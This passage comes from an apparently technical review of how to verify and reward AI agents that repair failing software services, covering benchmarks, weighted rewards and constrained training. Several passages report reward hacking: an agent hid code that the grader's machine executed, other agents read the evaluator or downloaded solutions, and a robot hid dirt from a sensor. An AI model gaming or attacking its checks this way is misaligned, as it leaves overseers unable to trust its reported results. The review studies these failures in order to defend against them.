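A much clearer case came from an earlier version of the tasks, in which Claude Opus 5 hid code in data it sent to the machine running the grader, and that machine executed the code. Fu and colleagues blame their badly built environment, which omitted the conditions for submitting a repair. But the agent attacked the grader instead of completing the task, and a recovery agent with similar access might do the same.

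### Diagnosis and repair can come apart

An agent can also fix a system without understanding the fault. Clark and colleagues' SREGym benchmark asks each agent for a diagnosis and then a repair, and grades them separately. Repairs succeeded in 68 to 89 per cent of runs with a correct diagnosis and 22 to 62 per cent of runs with a wrong one. A reward for successful repair would therefore also reinforce many lucky or poorly understood repairs.

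Some of those successes came from repeated attempts. In tests without background disturbances, the repair agent Stratus with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Retrying is sensible when the agent can undo its changes, as Stratus can. But each failed attempt on a live service may disturb users, and a final check on the system won't measure that harm.

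SREGym also includes failures that continue after their original cause is gone. For example, a brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded. These problems combine a trigger in the application with a resource limit elsewhere. Agents usually found the trigger but never identified how it interacted with the resource limit. They still sometimes restored service by correcting the application's settings and restarting it. An undiscovered resource limit could then contribute to the next failure. SREGym checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, but Fu and colleagues found no description of a waiting period in that check.

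A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a suitable repair either. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could turn a diagnosis into a repair plan, using 302 incidents on a demonstration online shop. The five models given retrieved reference material named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7 per cent of incidents. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of their plans were invalid. Most invalid plans used the wrong kind of repair, such as restarting a service when the fault was in a traffic rule.

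A plan counts as invalid here if it doesn't match an entry on the researchers' list for that incident, including required details such as which dependency to repair. None of the five models produced a valid plan for any of the 96 incidents involving DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Qi and colleagues explain that the plans often left out the required dependency. Excluding the DNS incidents raises the best model's share of valid plans from 60 to 88 per cent. The overall result therefore depends heavily on one group of faults and on a strict format.

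Qi and colleagues also ran one model's plans on a live system and reported 146 recoveries in 302 incidents. They counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the list of valid repairs, and all 146 plans that met this condition worked. The test supports the listed repairs, but it doesn't show how many of the other 156 plans would have worked. The researchers created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately disrupts a running system. Clark and colleagues argue that such tools produce symptoms that only switching off the tool can really cure.

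### What a stricter verifier needs

These results suggest several requirements for a verifier, the automatic check that decides whether a repair counts as successful. One is that the agent must not be able to read or change the verifier. In InfraBench, 22 of the 27 commands that Gao and colleagues flagged as risky were attempts to find out about the evaluator. One agent ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution. The coding benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) guards against this by running the agent's code under an account that can't read the expected answers or write to the reward file. It also stops the agent's processes before calculating the reward. In a repair test, stopping them would prevent a background script from restarting a broken service just long enough to pass.

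The verifier then has to wait while traffic continues. In Incident-Arena, the three-minute measurement starts at the beginning of a full traffic cycle, so an agent can't pick a quiet moment. The stress test shows why this wait is useful, since a single successful write misled the agent but wasn't enough to pass the outcome gate.

A restart reveals repairs that exist only in a running program's memory. If an agent corrects a network setting but doesn't save it, the service works until the machine reboots and loads the old value. Repeating the fault's trigger tests whether the system now withstands the event that broke it. A thorough verifier does both and also checks data and the parts of the system that the agent had no reason to touch.

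The verifier also needs testing, starting with a run in which the agent does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, using the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some customers ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the benchmark counts an empty reply to these requests as a success. A program that always returned nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that does nothing could also pass a repair test whenever the fault clears by itself. This is a realistic danger, since Candea and colleagues estimated that most application failures and hardware faults are transient.

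A verifier should also pass a known good repair, since one that rejects everything would still fail the do-nothing run. Fu and colleagues ran both checks once on each of the 20 tasks. The reference repair passed and doing nothing failed on every task, but single runs don't rule out occasional errors.

A benchmark that rejects a do-nothing run could still accept the restart loop that clears many of ITBench's alerts. Designers should therefore also test the restart loop on any fault that needs a lasting repair, and make sure the benchmark rejects it.

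New agents may find ways past checks that stopped older ones. On one coding benchmark, Luo and colleagues confirmed reward hacking in 24 per cent of the compared tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 per cent for the newer Claude Fable 5 and 11 per cent for the later Fable 5.1. These figures show that an old audit can be a poor guide to the next model, although the differences may not come from the models' tendencies alone, because test conditions weren't the same for all models.

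Blocking a known exploit may not be enough. In one task, a patch stopped an agent from reaching protected information through the project's version history, and the old commands no longer worked. But in seven new attempts, one agent found a copy of a hidden test elsewhere on the machine. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend running agents again from scratch after every patch and auditing their new successes. The same advice applies to a repair verifier whenever its operator changes the checks or the agent's underlying model.

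### What a strict verifier can still miss

A three-minute check is too short to reveal a slow fault. If a memory leak brings a service down every six hours, a restarted service will pass the outcome gate. A check that restarts it again will also miss the leak, because restarting frees the memory. The verifier would have to wait six hours or reproduce the leak faster. If memory use grows with the number of requests, three minutes at 120 times the normal traffic would reproduce six hours of leaking, but few services could handle that load. Over 10,000 practice incidents in training, a six-hour check takes 60,000 hours of machine time, compared with 500 hours for a three-minute check.

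The gates also don't count harm to users before the agent declares the incident over. An agent could interrupt every customer's session for half an hour and still pass if the system ends up healthy and the protected data are intact. Tian and colleagues' measure of failed and slow requests would include that harm. Damage that nobody thought to list, such as a lost report outside the protected data, could escape both kinds of check.

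Stricter checks can also reject good repairs. A correct repair may need longer than three minutes to clear a large queue, and an unusual but effective repair may require a change that the test's designer didn't allow. If training repeatedly punishes such repairs, the agent will learn to avoid them. Reviewing samples of both rejected and accepted repairs would help designers find these mistakes.

Some of these tests can't be run on a live service. A new incident has no reference repair, and operators can't rerun the incident to see what would have happened if nobody had acted. Restarting a production database to test a repair could cause another outage. Operators can watch for the fault to return and try the repair on a separate copy of the system, but the copy may lack the traffic or data that caused the failure.

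Hidden checks also offer less protection in training than in a one-off test. Over thousands of passes and failures, an agent learns which repairs the verifier accepts, even if it never sees the verifier's code. If the waiting period is always three minutes, for instance, training may favour temporary repairs that last four. Varying the length of the wait and how the test triggers the fault would make the checks harder to exploit. None of these studies trained a repair agent against a strict verifier, so they don't show how serious the problem would be.

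## Adding resource use and other costs to the reward

A stricter verifier changes which repairs count as successful. Designers more often leave the check alone and add the missing costs to the reward, usually as a weighted sum:

$$R=-\Big(w_T\,T+w_C\,C+w_D\,D+\sum_k p_k N_k\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the repair time in minutes, $C$ is resource use, such as processor hours, and $D$ is disruption, such as the number of dropped requests. $N_k$ is the number of times the agent took undesirable action $k$, such as restarting the wrong machine, and $p_k$ is the penalty for each occurrence.

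### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one harm the agent will accept to reduce the other. If the reward subtracts 1 point for each minute of repair time and 0.01 for each dropped request, the agent will drop up to 100 requests to save a minute. If the reward leaves out a harm, the agent will accept any amount of it to save a second.

A simple case comes from Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*. They describe a service that runs on several machines, any of which an attacker may take over. A controller on each machine sees only security alerts, from which it estimates the probability $b$ that an attacker is in control. It then either waits or recovers the machine by replacing its software, and it minimises

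$$\eta\,T^{(R)}+F^{(R)}$$

where $T^{(R)}$ is the average time to recovery and $F^{(R)}$ is the frequency of recoveries. Each time step in which an attacker keeps control costs $\eta$, and each recovery costs 1. Looking one step ahead, waiting costs $\eta b$ on average, so recovery is cheaper when $b>1/\eta$. With $\eta=2$ the controller acts when it is more than 50 per cent sure of an attack, and with $\eta=10$ it acts at 10 per cent. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under mild assumptions, the best long-run strategy also recovers a machine once $b$ passes some threshold. The weight therefore largely determines how readily the controller interrupts a machine that may be healthy.

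Current language-model agents learn from rewards of the same kind. *E2E-REME* (2026) describes a small model trained to write repair scripts, with the reward

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]+0.1\,r_{\text{struct}}+0.1\,r_{\text{exec}}+0.5\,r_{\text{eff}}-2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{unsafe}]$$

The terms $r_{\text{struct}}$ and $r_{\text{exec}}$ reward a valid script that runs without errors, and $r_{\text{eff}}$ rewards short reasoning when the repair succeeds. If each of these is between 0 and 1, the positive terms total at most 1.7, so an unsafe script always scores below zero, even if it repairs the fault.

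The weight on short reasoning is more questionable. If we ignore the two small terms, a model that repairs every fault with long reasoning averages 1 point, the same as a model that repairs only two-thirds of faults with the shortest possible reasoning, though few operators would consider them equally good.

Training with this reward nonetheless raised the model's repair rate on a demonstration online shop from 23–35 per cent, depending on the difficulty, to 70–87 per cent. The experiments removed stages of training but not individual reward terms, so they don't show whether the bonus for brevity lowered the repair rate. The success check was also narrow. After a processor overload, for example, it measured only processor use on the affected service. Damage elsewhere would lower the score only if the action that caused it was on the reward's list of unsafe actions.

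### A cheaper repair that leaves the service short

Adding a real cost to a misleading reward can make it more misleading. Suppose a shop's checkout service runs on three replicas, identical copies that share the traffic, and all three have crashed. The health check passes as soon as one replica is live. The agent loses 1 point for each minute taken and 2 points for each replica restarted.

| Repair | Minutes | Charge for restarts | Reward |
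|---|---|---|---|
| Restore all three replicas | 12 | 6 | −18 |
| Restore one replica | 4 | 2 | −6 |

The agent restores one replica and stops, which may be enough at night. But if each replica can handle 100 requests a second and the evening peak is 250, the checkout will fail 150 requests a second during the peak, or 540,000 an hour.

The partial repair already scored 8 points higher on repair time alone, and the restart penalty widens the gap to 12. Changing the size of that penalty can't fix this, because the full repair always needs more restarts. The reward needs a term for the missing capacity. If it subtracts $c$ points for each replica still down at the end, the partial repair scores $-6-2c$, so the agent restores all three only when $c$ is above 6. At $c=5$ it still restores only one, for a score of −16.

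Restoring two replicas in 8 minutes would score $-12-c$, which never beats both of the other options, so a small change in $c$ around 6 moves the agent straight from the smallest repair to the largest. The designer could avoid this by making the health check require three live replicas, but would first have to notice that one replica isn't enough.

### How designers choose the weights

Weights often come from trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the trained program drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training length the team used while adjusting them.

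Knox and colleagues propose a check that needs no training. The designer picks a safe default $B$, a risky action's good outcome $C$ and its bad outcome $A$, then finds the probability $p$ of the good outcome at which the reward $G$ rates the gamble and the default equally:

$$G(B)=p\,G(C)+(1-p)\,G(A)$$

For nine driving rewards, they compared a parked car with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The other two preferred the parked car, but would still have approved of a driver who crashed far more often than a drunk 16-year-old, by the researchers' rough estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

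The same check works for repair. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each minute of repair and 500 points for losing a database. Calling an engineer takes 60 minutes, while a risky automatic repair takes 5 minutes but may destroy the database. The risky repair saves 55 points, so the agent prefers it whenever the chance of destroying the database is below 55/500, or 11 per cent. An operator who accepts a risk of at most one in a thousand needs a penalty of 55,000 points. A penalty of 500 may have looked severe next to repairs that take minutes, but it allows risks up to 110 times the operator's limit.

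Very large penalties can stop an agent from learning. *REACH* (2025) describes a program that moves services between machines to make an application respond faster, with a penalty for moving them. If that penalty is too high, the program may settle on doing nothing before it explores the useful moves. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the correct penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the full value as the agent improves.

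### A small weight on a large difference

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, show how much a weighted sum can hide. They re-evaluated Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini's 2019 autoscaler, which uses reinforcement learning to add and remove computing capacity as traffic changes. Its cost function has the same form as one for repair, although the task is scaling. The weights are 0.90 for violations of the service agreement, 0.09 for resource use and 0.01 for reconfigurations.

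In tests without disturbances, the learned policy made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, while a simple threshold rule made 56. At 0.01 each, the extra reconfigurations added a penalty of only about 14 units. The threshold rule was already ahead by 99 units, and raising the weight on reconfigurations to 0.30 increased its lead to 487. The small weight therefore understated how much worse the learned policy was, but none of the weights that Khilji and colleagues tried changed the winner in any test condition.

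For a repair agent, a reconfiguration might be a restart that logs customers out. An operator who saw only the total cost wouldn't know that one agent did this 27 times as often as another.

The choice of baseline affected the comparison more than the reward weights did. With monitoring data delayed by 10 seconds, the learned policy beat the threshold rule by 965 units but beat a controller modelled on the standard Kubernetes autoscaler by only 23. Without the delay, the Kubernetes-style controller beat the learned policy by about 32. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting violations, reconfigurations, overload peaks and slow responses separately so operators can apply their own weights.

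### Penalties with a ceiling

Capping a penalty also changes the exchange rate between rewards and penalties. In *OpenSec*, a benchmark for agents that respond to cyberattacks, a correct containment action earns 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 0.5, and each step subtracts 0.1. The penalties for wrong actions stop growing once they reach a cap for that category of action, and failing to contain the attacker carries no penalty.

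Suppose an agent thinks that isolating a particular machine would be correct with probability $p$. Before the cap, the expected gain is

$$p-0.5(1-p)-0.1$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 40 per cent. Once the penalties have reached the cap, another wrong action costs only its step, so the agent gains on average by isolating any machine with more than a 10 per cent chance of being the right one. The same reward therefore discourages an unsure agent from acting at first, and later encourages it to isolate almost everything.

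The scores of four models current in January 2026 fit this analysis. Each responded to 40 simulated attacks.

| Model | Reward | Took any containment action | Took at least one wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 scored second highest although it took a wrong action in more than four-fifths of the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained and scored lowest. The low score is partly fair, because it took no containment action in over a third of the attacks. When it did act, it wasn't much more accurate than the others, since all four models took between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong actions for every correct one.

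None of these models had trained on the reward, so the results don't show how training on it would change a model's behaviour. *OpenSec* also reports a preliminary experiment in training a small model on the reward's separate components. The trained model took a wrong action in 70 per cent of attacks and a correct one in 47.5 per cent. The paper finds no clear improvement over Claude Sonnet 4.5, but comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of training.

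### Rewards with fewer terms

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tried removing most of the weights from the reward for agents that defend simulated computer networks. The usual rewards in this field combine many penalties, which the researchers describe as drawing "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between network states and actions. They compared such a reward with one that gives +1 when the attacker controls no machines, −1 when it controls all of them, and 0 otherwise. They trained 25 agents for each reward and setting, and scored all of them by how many machines the attacker controlled.

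In the simpler of two simulators, the attacker controlled an average of 2.0 machines with the short reward and 6.2 with the complex one. In the more realistic simulator, the best reward had only one term, +1 for keeping the attacker confined to its entry point on the user network. The attacker controlled an average of 1.29 machines with this reward, compared with 1.41 with the simulator's standard reward. Agents trained on it also used the costly "restore" action less often, although nothing in their reward penalised it, possibly because an unnecessary restore wastes a turn that the agent needs for something else.

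The shorter reward did worse than the standard reward on some measures. In the realistic simulator's worst cases, the attacker controlled about 3.1 machines under the shorter reward, compared with 2.0 under the standard one. The attacker also disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. An operator who cares mainly about that server might prefer the standard reward.

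Simple rewards also work only if the agent reaches a good state often enough to learn from it. Bates and colleagues point out that their episodes begin with a healthy or nearly healthy network. A repair agent begins with a broken system, so it might rarely earn the reward by chance. In the simpler simulator, an agent that received only the −1 for total defeat did worst, losing 10.3 machines on average.

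### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

When success is rare, designers often add shaping rewards for progress. These can teach the wrong behaviour, as the points in CoastRunners did. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

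The slides explain a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*: adding a potential-based bonus never changes which policies are optimal. Without discounting, the reason is short. Each bonus is just the change in the potential $\Phi$, so the bonuses along a path from $s_0$ to $s_n$ add up to

$$\big[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\dots+\big[\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\big]=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

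The theorem also requires the final state to have a potential of zero. The total bonus is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the system, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time.

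A penalty for resource use generally isn't potential-based. Suppose an agent can bring a service to the same healthy state either by restarting it or by correcting a setting. A potential-based bonus would add the same total to both repairs, but a restart penalty lowers the score of only one. A speed bonus, such as Normann and colleagues' bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, similarly gives a fast repair a higher score than a slow one that ends in the same state. A designer could make elapsed time part of the state, but the zero potential at the end would then cancel the incentive to be fast.

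It is still reasonable to penalise something the operator cares about. If restarts do harm, a penalty for them should change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues draw the same distinction between trading one true goal against another, which can improve the overall result, and rewarding something that merely tends to accompany good results, which can make it worse. A designer who adds a speed bonus only to help the agent learn is changing the objective, perhaps without realising it.

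Shaping can help an agent find the highest-reward policy sooner, but the theorem also implies that it can't correct a reward that ranks the wrong repair highest. In the replica example, a designer might add a potential of 6 points for each live replica. Restoring one replica then earns 6 extra points, but the agent loses them when the incident ends and the potential returns to zero. The totals remain −6 for the partial repair and −18 for the full one, so the partial repair still scores higher.

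### Should a service level objective have a price?

Khilji and colleagues argue that a system must always respect the bound set by a service level objective (SLO), so treating the bound as one term to trade against others is "a category error". In a weighted sum, a large enough saving elsewhere can always offset a violation. With the Rossi autoscaler's weights, saving ten units of resource cost offsets one unit of violation.

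Setting a bound on availability already involves a trade-off. An availability target of 99.9 per cent allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and 99.99 per cent allows about 4. An operator who chooses the looser target has decided that the other 39 minutes aren't worth the cost of preventing them. Hammar and Stadler's system, for example, uses as few machines as possible while keeping availability above a minimum. The operator can adjust that minimum, and Hammar and Stadler suggest doing so if no strategy can meet it.

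With a bound, the operator still has to make the trade-off, but can make it openly and in units that customers would recognise. The agent can't make up for exceeding the limit with savings elsewhere. This makes a bound easier to inspect than a weight of 0.90, whose effect depends on the scale of every other term in the reward.

A bound is also cruder, because it treats 99.91 per cent and 99.99 per cent availability as equally good. Some designers therefore combine the two approaches. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes another autoscaler, which receives full reward for meeting the target, less as performance approaches the permitted limit, and a sharp penalty beyond it. That penalty is still one term in a weighted sum with processor use, stability and successful requests, so the agent can trade it against the others.

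A service has often already broken its SLO by the time a recovery agent starts work, so a rule against exceeding the error limit can't help the agent choose between two repairs that both begin above it. A limit is more useful when it covers a total that the agent can still keep down, such as failed requests over a month, or an action that it can always avoid, such as deleting customer data.

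## Constraints in place of a single score

A designer can also keep a limit out of the reward altogether. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises one reward while the expected total of each separate cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is its expected total of the $k$th cost, and $d_k$ is the limit on that cost. A recovery agent's reward might be minus the repair time, with a cost of 1 for each repair that does damage. The operator then chooses an acceptable rate of damage instead of a weight for damage in the reward.

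It can be much easier to specify how often a behaviour should occur than to choose a penalty weight that produces it, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) found in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a simulated character to reach a goal while meeting three requirements: looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99 per cent of the time and almost never running out of energy. They first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With penalties for only the first two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and still did the task well, while none of the 343 combinations for all three requirements succeeded.

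Roy and colleagues recommend costs that are 1 when a particular behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, because the budget is then how often the behaviour may occur. Budgets for other kinds of cost are harder to set. Roy and colleagues cite researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to learn the typical range of costs.

### A price that adjusts itself

Many training methods turn the constrained problem back into a single score, called the Lagrangian:

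$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ is a price per unit of cost. It does the same job as a weight in an ordinary reward, but the training process sets it. After each round of training, the price changes according to

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k)\big\}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

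Suppose a fast repair takes 5 minutes and does damage 20 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 20 minutes and does damage 2 per cent of the time. The operator accepts damage in at most 10 per cent of incidents. If the agent uses the fast repair in a share $p$ of incidents, it must satisfy

$$0.20\,p+0.02\,(1-p)\le 0.10,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\le\tfrac{4}{9}$$

The best policy uses the fast repair 4/9 of the time. Repairs then take 13.3 minutes on average, and the agent does as much damage as the operator allows, since it gains nothing by doing less.

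No fixed weight reliably produces this policy. If each damaging repair adds a penalty of $\lambda$ minutes, the expected total is $5+0.20\lambda$ minutes for the fast repair and $20+0.02\lambda$ for the slow one. The agent always chooses the fast repair when $\lambda$ is below 83.3 and the slow one when it is above. At exactly 83.3, every mixture has the same expected total, so the agent has no reason to settle on 4/9. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that, in general, the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random, and that maximizing a single reward built from the correct multipliers isn't guaranteed to find it.

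An adjusting penalty can also work poorly here, because it may never settle. Suppose it starts at zero with $\eta=100$, and the agent fully adapts to each new penalty. The fast repair exceeds the budget by 10 percentage points, so the penalty rises by 10 minutes a round until it reaches 90. The agent then switches to the slow repair, which is 8 points under budget. The penalty drops to 82, and the agent switches back. From then on the penalty cycles between 76 and 92, and the agent uses the fast repair in four rounds out of nine.

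Damage averages exactly 10 per cent over the cycle, but each round's policy does damage either 20 per cent or 2 per cent of the time. An operator who stops training and deploys the latest policy may therefore get one that does twice the permitted damage. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the same kind of oscillation in a two-action simulation. It proposes changing the policy much more slowly than the penalty for damage, and notes that nearly all papers that update the two at different speeds do the opposite.

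Operators may also dislike an agent that picks repairs at random, because its choices are hard to explain. The agent has less need for randomness if it can tell risky incidents from safe ones. Suppose the fast repair does damage 5 per cent of the time in half of all incidents and 35 per cent of the time in the other half, an average of 20 per cent, as before. An agent that uses it only in the safer half takes 12.5 minutes on average and does damage in 3.5 per cent of incidents, both lower than for the random mixture.

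### A budget on the average and a limit on each action

An agent trained to minimise time under the 10 per cent budget would use the remaining 6.5 points by also choosing the fast repair in 39 per cent of the riskier incidents. Average repair time would fall to 9.5 minutes, but each of those extra fast repairs would carry a 35 per cent chance of damage.

A 10 per cent limit on the risk of each action would forbid them and leave the policy that takes 12.5 minutes. Such a limit is only as reliable as the agent's risk estimates, and it doesn't cap the total risk across incidents. An agent that takes a permitted 9 per cent risk in each of 1,000 incidents will do damage in about 90 of them.

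A budget on average cost can hide very bad incidents. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but the cost in each of those ten episodes is four times the budget. For a recovery agent, those could be the incidents in which it turns a minor fault into a long outage.

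The two kinds of limit can work together. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that calculates a limit for each action from the remaining budget and the remaining time.

### Separate limits for separate risks

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) applies both kinds of limit to a recovery agent for microservice systems, which are applications made of many small connected services. The agent can choose one of twelve repairs, escalate to a human, wait for more evidence or do nothing. It earns 1 point for resolving an incident, earns nothing for a partial repair or an escalation, and loses points for a false remediation, which is a repair that fails or makes the incident worse. Each false remediation also has a constraint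 cost of 1, and the main experiment set the budget for this cost at 0.10.

A filter also checks each proposed repair for three kinds of risk. Blast radius is how widely the repair would disturb other services. The system learns to predict it from data on which services' health changed within 60 seconds of earlier repairs. Reversibility is the predicted chance that a rollback would succeed in time. Uncertainty is how much five models' predictions of the outcome differ. The filter rejects the repair if its blast radius or uncertainty is above a set limit, or if its reversibility is below one.

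Separate limits keep information that a single risk score would lose. In the researchers' example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70 per cent chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache. In a weighted sum, a small blast radius could offset the risk of an irreversible repair.

One test cut the payment service off from the network. The runbook's fixed rules called for a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The filter rejected that restart because its irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. The agent drained the service's connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

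Dai and colleagues trained the agent offline, from records of past decisions. Their method adjusts a multiplier as described above and lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the records. The records came from a simulated operator, not a real operations team. The researchers injected 1,664 faults into Train Ticket, a demonstration railway-booking application with 41 services, and the simulated operator made 8,320 decisions, exploring at random a quarter of the time.

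| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Decisions escalated | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% | 138 |
| Language model without risk limits | 0.724 | 0.214 | 0% | 154 |
| CMDP with one combined cost | 0.771 | 0.142 | 22.1% | 132 |
| Full agent with a fixed escalation threshold | 0.779 | 0.124 | 43.8% | 136 |
| Full agent | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% | 126 |

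Compared with the runbook, the full agent reduced false remediation by 39 per cent and recovery time by 9 per cent, so limiting risk didn't slow recovery in this test.

### How much of the improvement comes from asking for help

The agent still exceeded its budget of 0.10, with a rate of 0.112. The standard deviation across the five training runs was only 0.003, so the overshoot is unlikely to be due to chance. With a budget of 0.05 the rate was 0.078, and with a budget of 0.20 it was 0.162. The agent therefore exceeded the two stricter budgets, which a cautious operator would be most likely to choose.

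Dai and colleagues call the budget a hard requirement, but they describe their reasoning as "a behavioral-control argument, not a formal guarantee". It assumes that the training records cover the situations the agent will meet, which nobody can verify. Lagrangian methods more generally can overshoot the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* notes that when the policy is a neural network, they don't guarantee that even the average cost stays within budget.

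An operator can at least measure how often an agent exceeds its budget before relying on it. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) runs each trained policy in 100 test episodes, counts those that exceed the budget, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate. If none of the 100 episodes exceeds it, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent. In eight of the paper's fifteen failing cases, even the median episode was over budget, which means the policy had learned unsafe behaviour rather than failing only in a few unlucky episodes.

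Escalation accounts for a large part of the agent's advantage over the runbook. The agent handed 36.5 per cent of its decisions to a human, while the runbook handed over none. If the false remediation rate is a share of all decisions, as the formula for the constraint implies, then at least 17.6 per cent of the agent's own repairs were false (11.2/63.5), compared with 18.3 per cent for the runbook. A runbook that escalated 36.5 per cent of its decisions at random would have had a false remediation rate of 11.6 per cent, almost the same as the trained agent's 11.2 per cent.

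The agent compares more favourably with other learned methods. When the researchers tuned each method to escalate about 34 per cent of decisions, the full agent had a false remediation rate of 0.114, compared with 0.138 to 0.148 for the others. This is good evidence that the full design makes better use of a given number of escalations. The comparison didn't include the runbook, so how much the agent improves on simple rules remains unclear.

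The success rate also includes incidents that humans solved after the agent escalated them. Under the strictest budget, escalations rose to 48.2 per cent and success to 0.803. Under the loosest budget, escalations fell to 18.4 per cent and success to 0.768. Escalating is often the right decision, but an operator who reads the success rate of 0.786 as the share of incidents the agent can handle alone will have far too few staff.

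The agent is also designed to escalate less when the engineers on call are busy. With their load at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it escalated only 2.8 per cent of decisions. This protects the engineers' time, but it gives the agent the most freedom when fewer people are available to correct it. The study doesn't report false remediation separately for busy periods.

An incident counts as resolved if the metrics recover within 60 seconds. An agent that restarts a leaking service therefore earns the full reward without penalty, even though the service fails again six hours later.

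### Harms that nobody lists

The main objection to constraints, as the leaking service illustrates, is that a cost function is itself a proxy, so the agent isn't penalized for any harm the function leaves out. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constrained training "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the related point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack a flawed reward.

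An October 2026 experiment shows how well penalising specific behaviour can work when the designer knows every way to cheat. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a simulated room with four patches of dirt. A cleaning robot can carry each patch to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that can't detect dirt under the rug, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. An agent trained only on the proxy reward hid two patches and delivered none.

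Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the agent covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. Removing a patch from the sensor's view earned only 1 point, so hiding one now lost the agent a point overall. The new agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The final sensor reading was the same as before.

In this small world the costs capture the gap between proxy and true reward exactly:

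$$\text{sensor gain}=\text{patches delivered}+\text{cost}$$

This holds because each patch that disappears from view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot. If a designer stopped every episode before the cost could exceed $K$, at most $K$ of the patches counted in the sensor's gain could be false in every episode, not just on average.

The experiment used a fixed penalty, so it tested a weighted sum rather than a hard limit. In the final run, the sensor gain was 3, two patches reached the bin and the cost was 1. The robot had covered nothing, so it must have finished with dirt on board, although Osei describes the policy as free of this behaviour.

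Besides having the penalty, the second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and true performance fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty may remove the incentive to cheat, but the agent also seems to need help finding the honest solution. All training used a single room layout.

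A live service has no such exact formula. A designer who has seen an agent silence alerts can add a penalty for changing alert rules, but that penalty won't cover restarting a service in a way that hides a leak, or deleting a queue of customer emails.

### Permitting only repairs that can be undone

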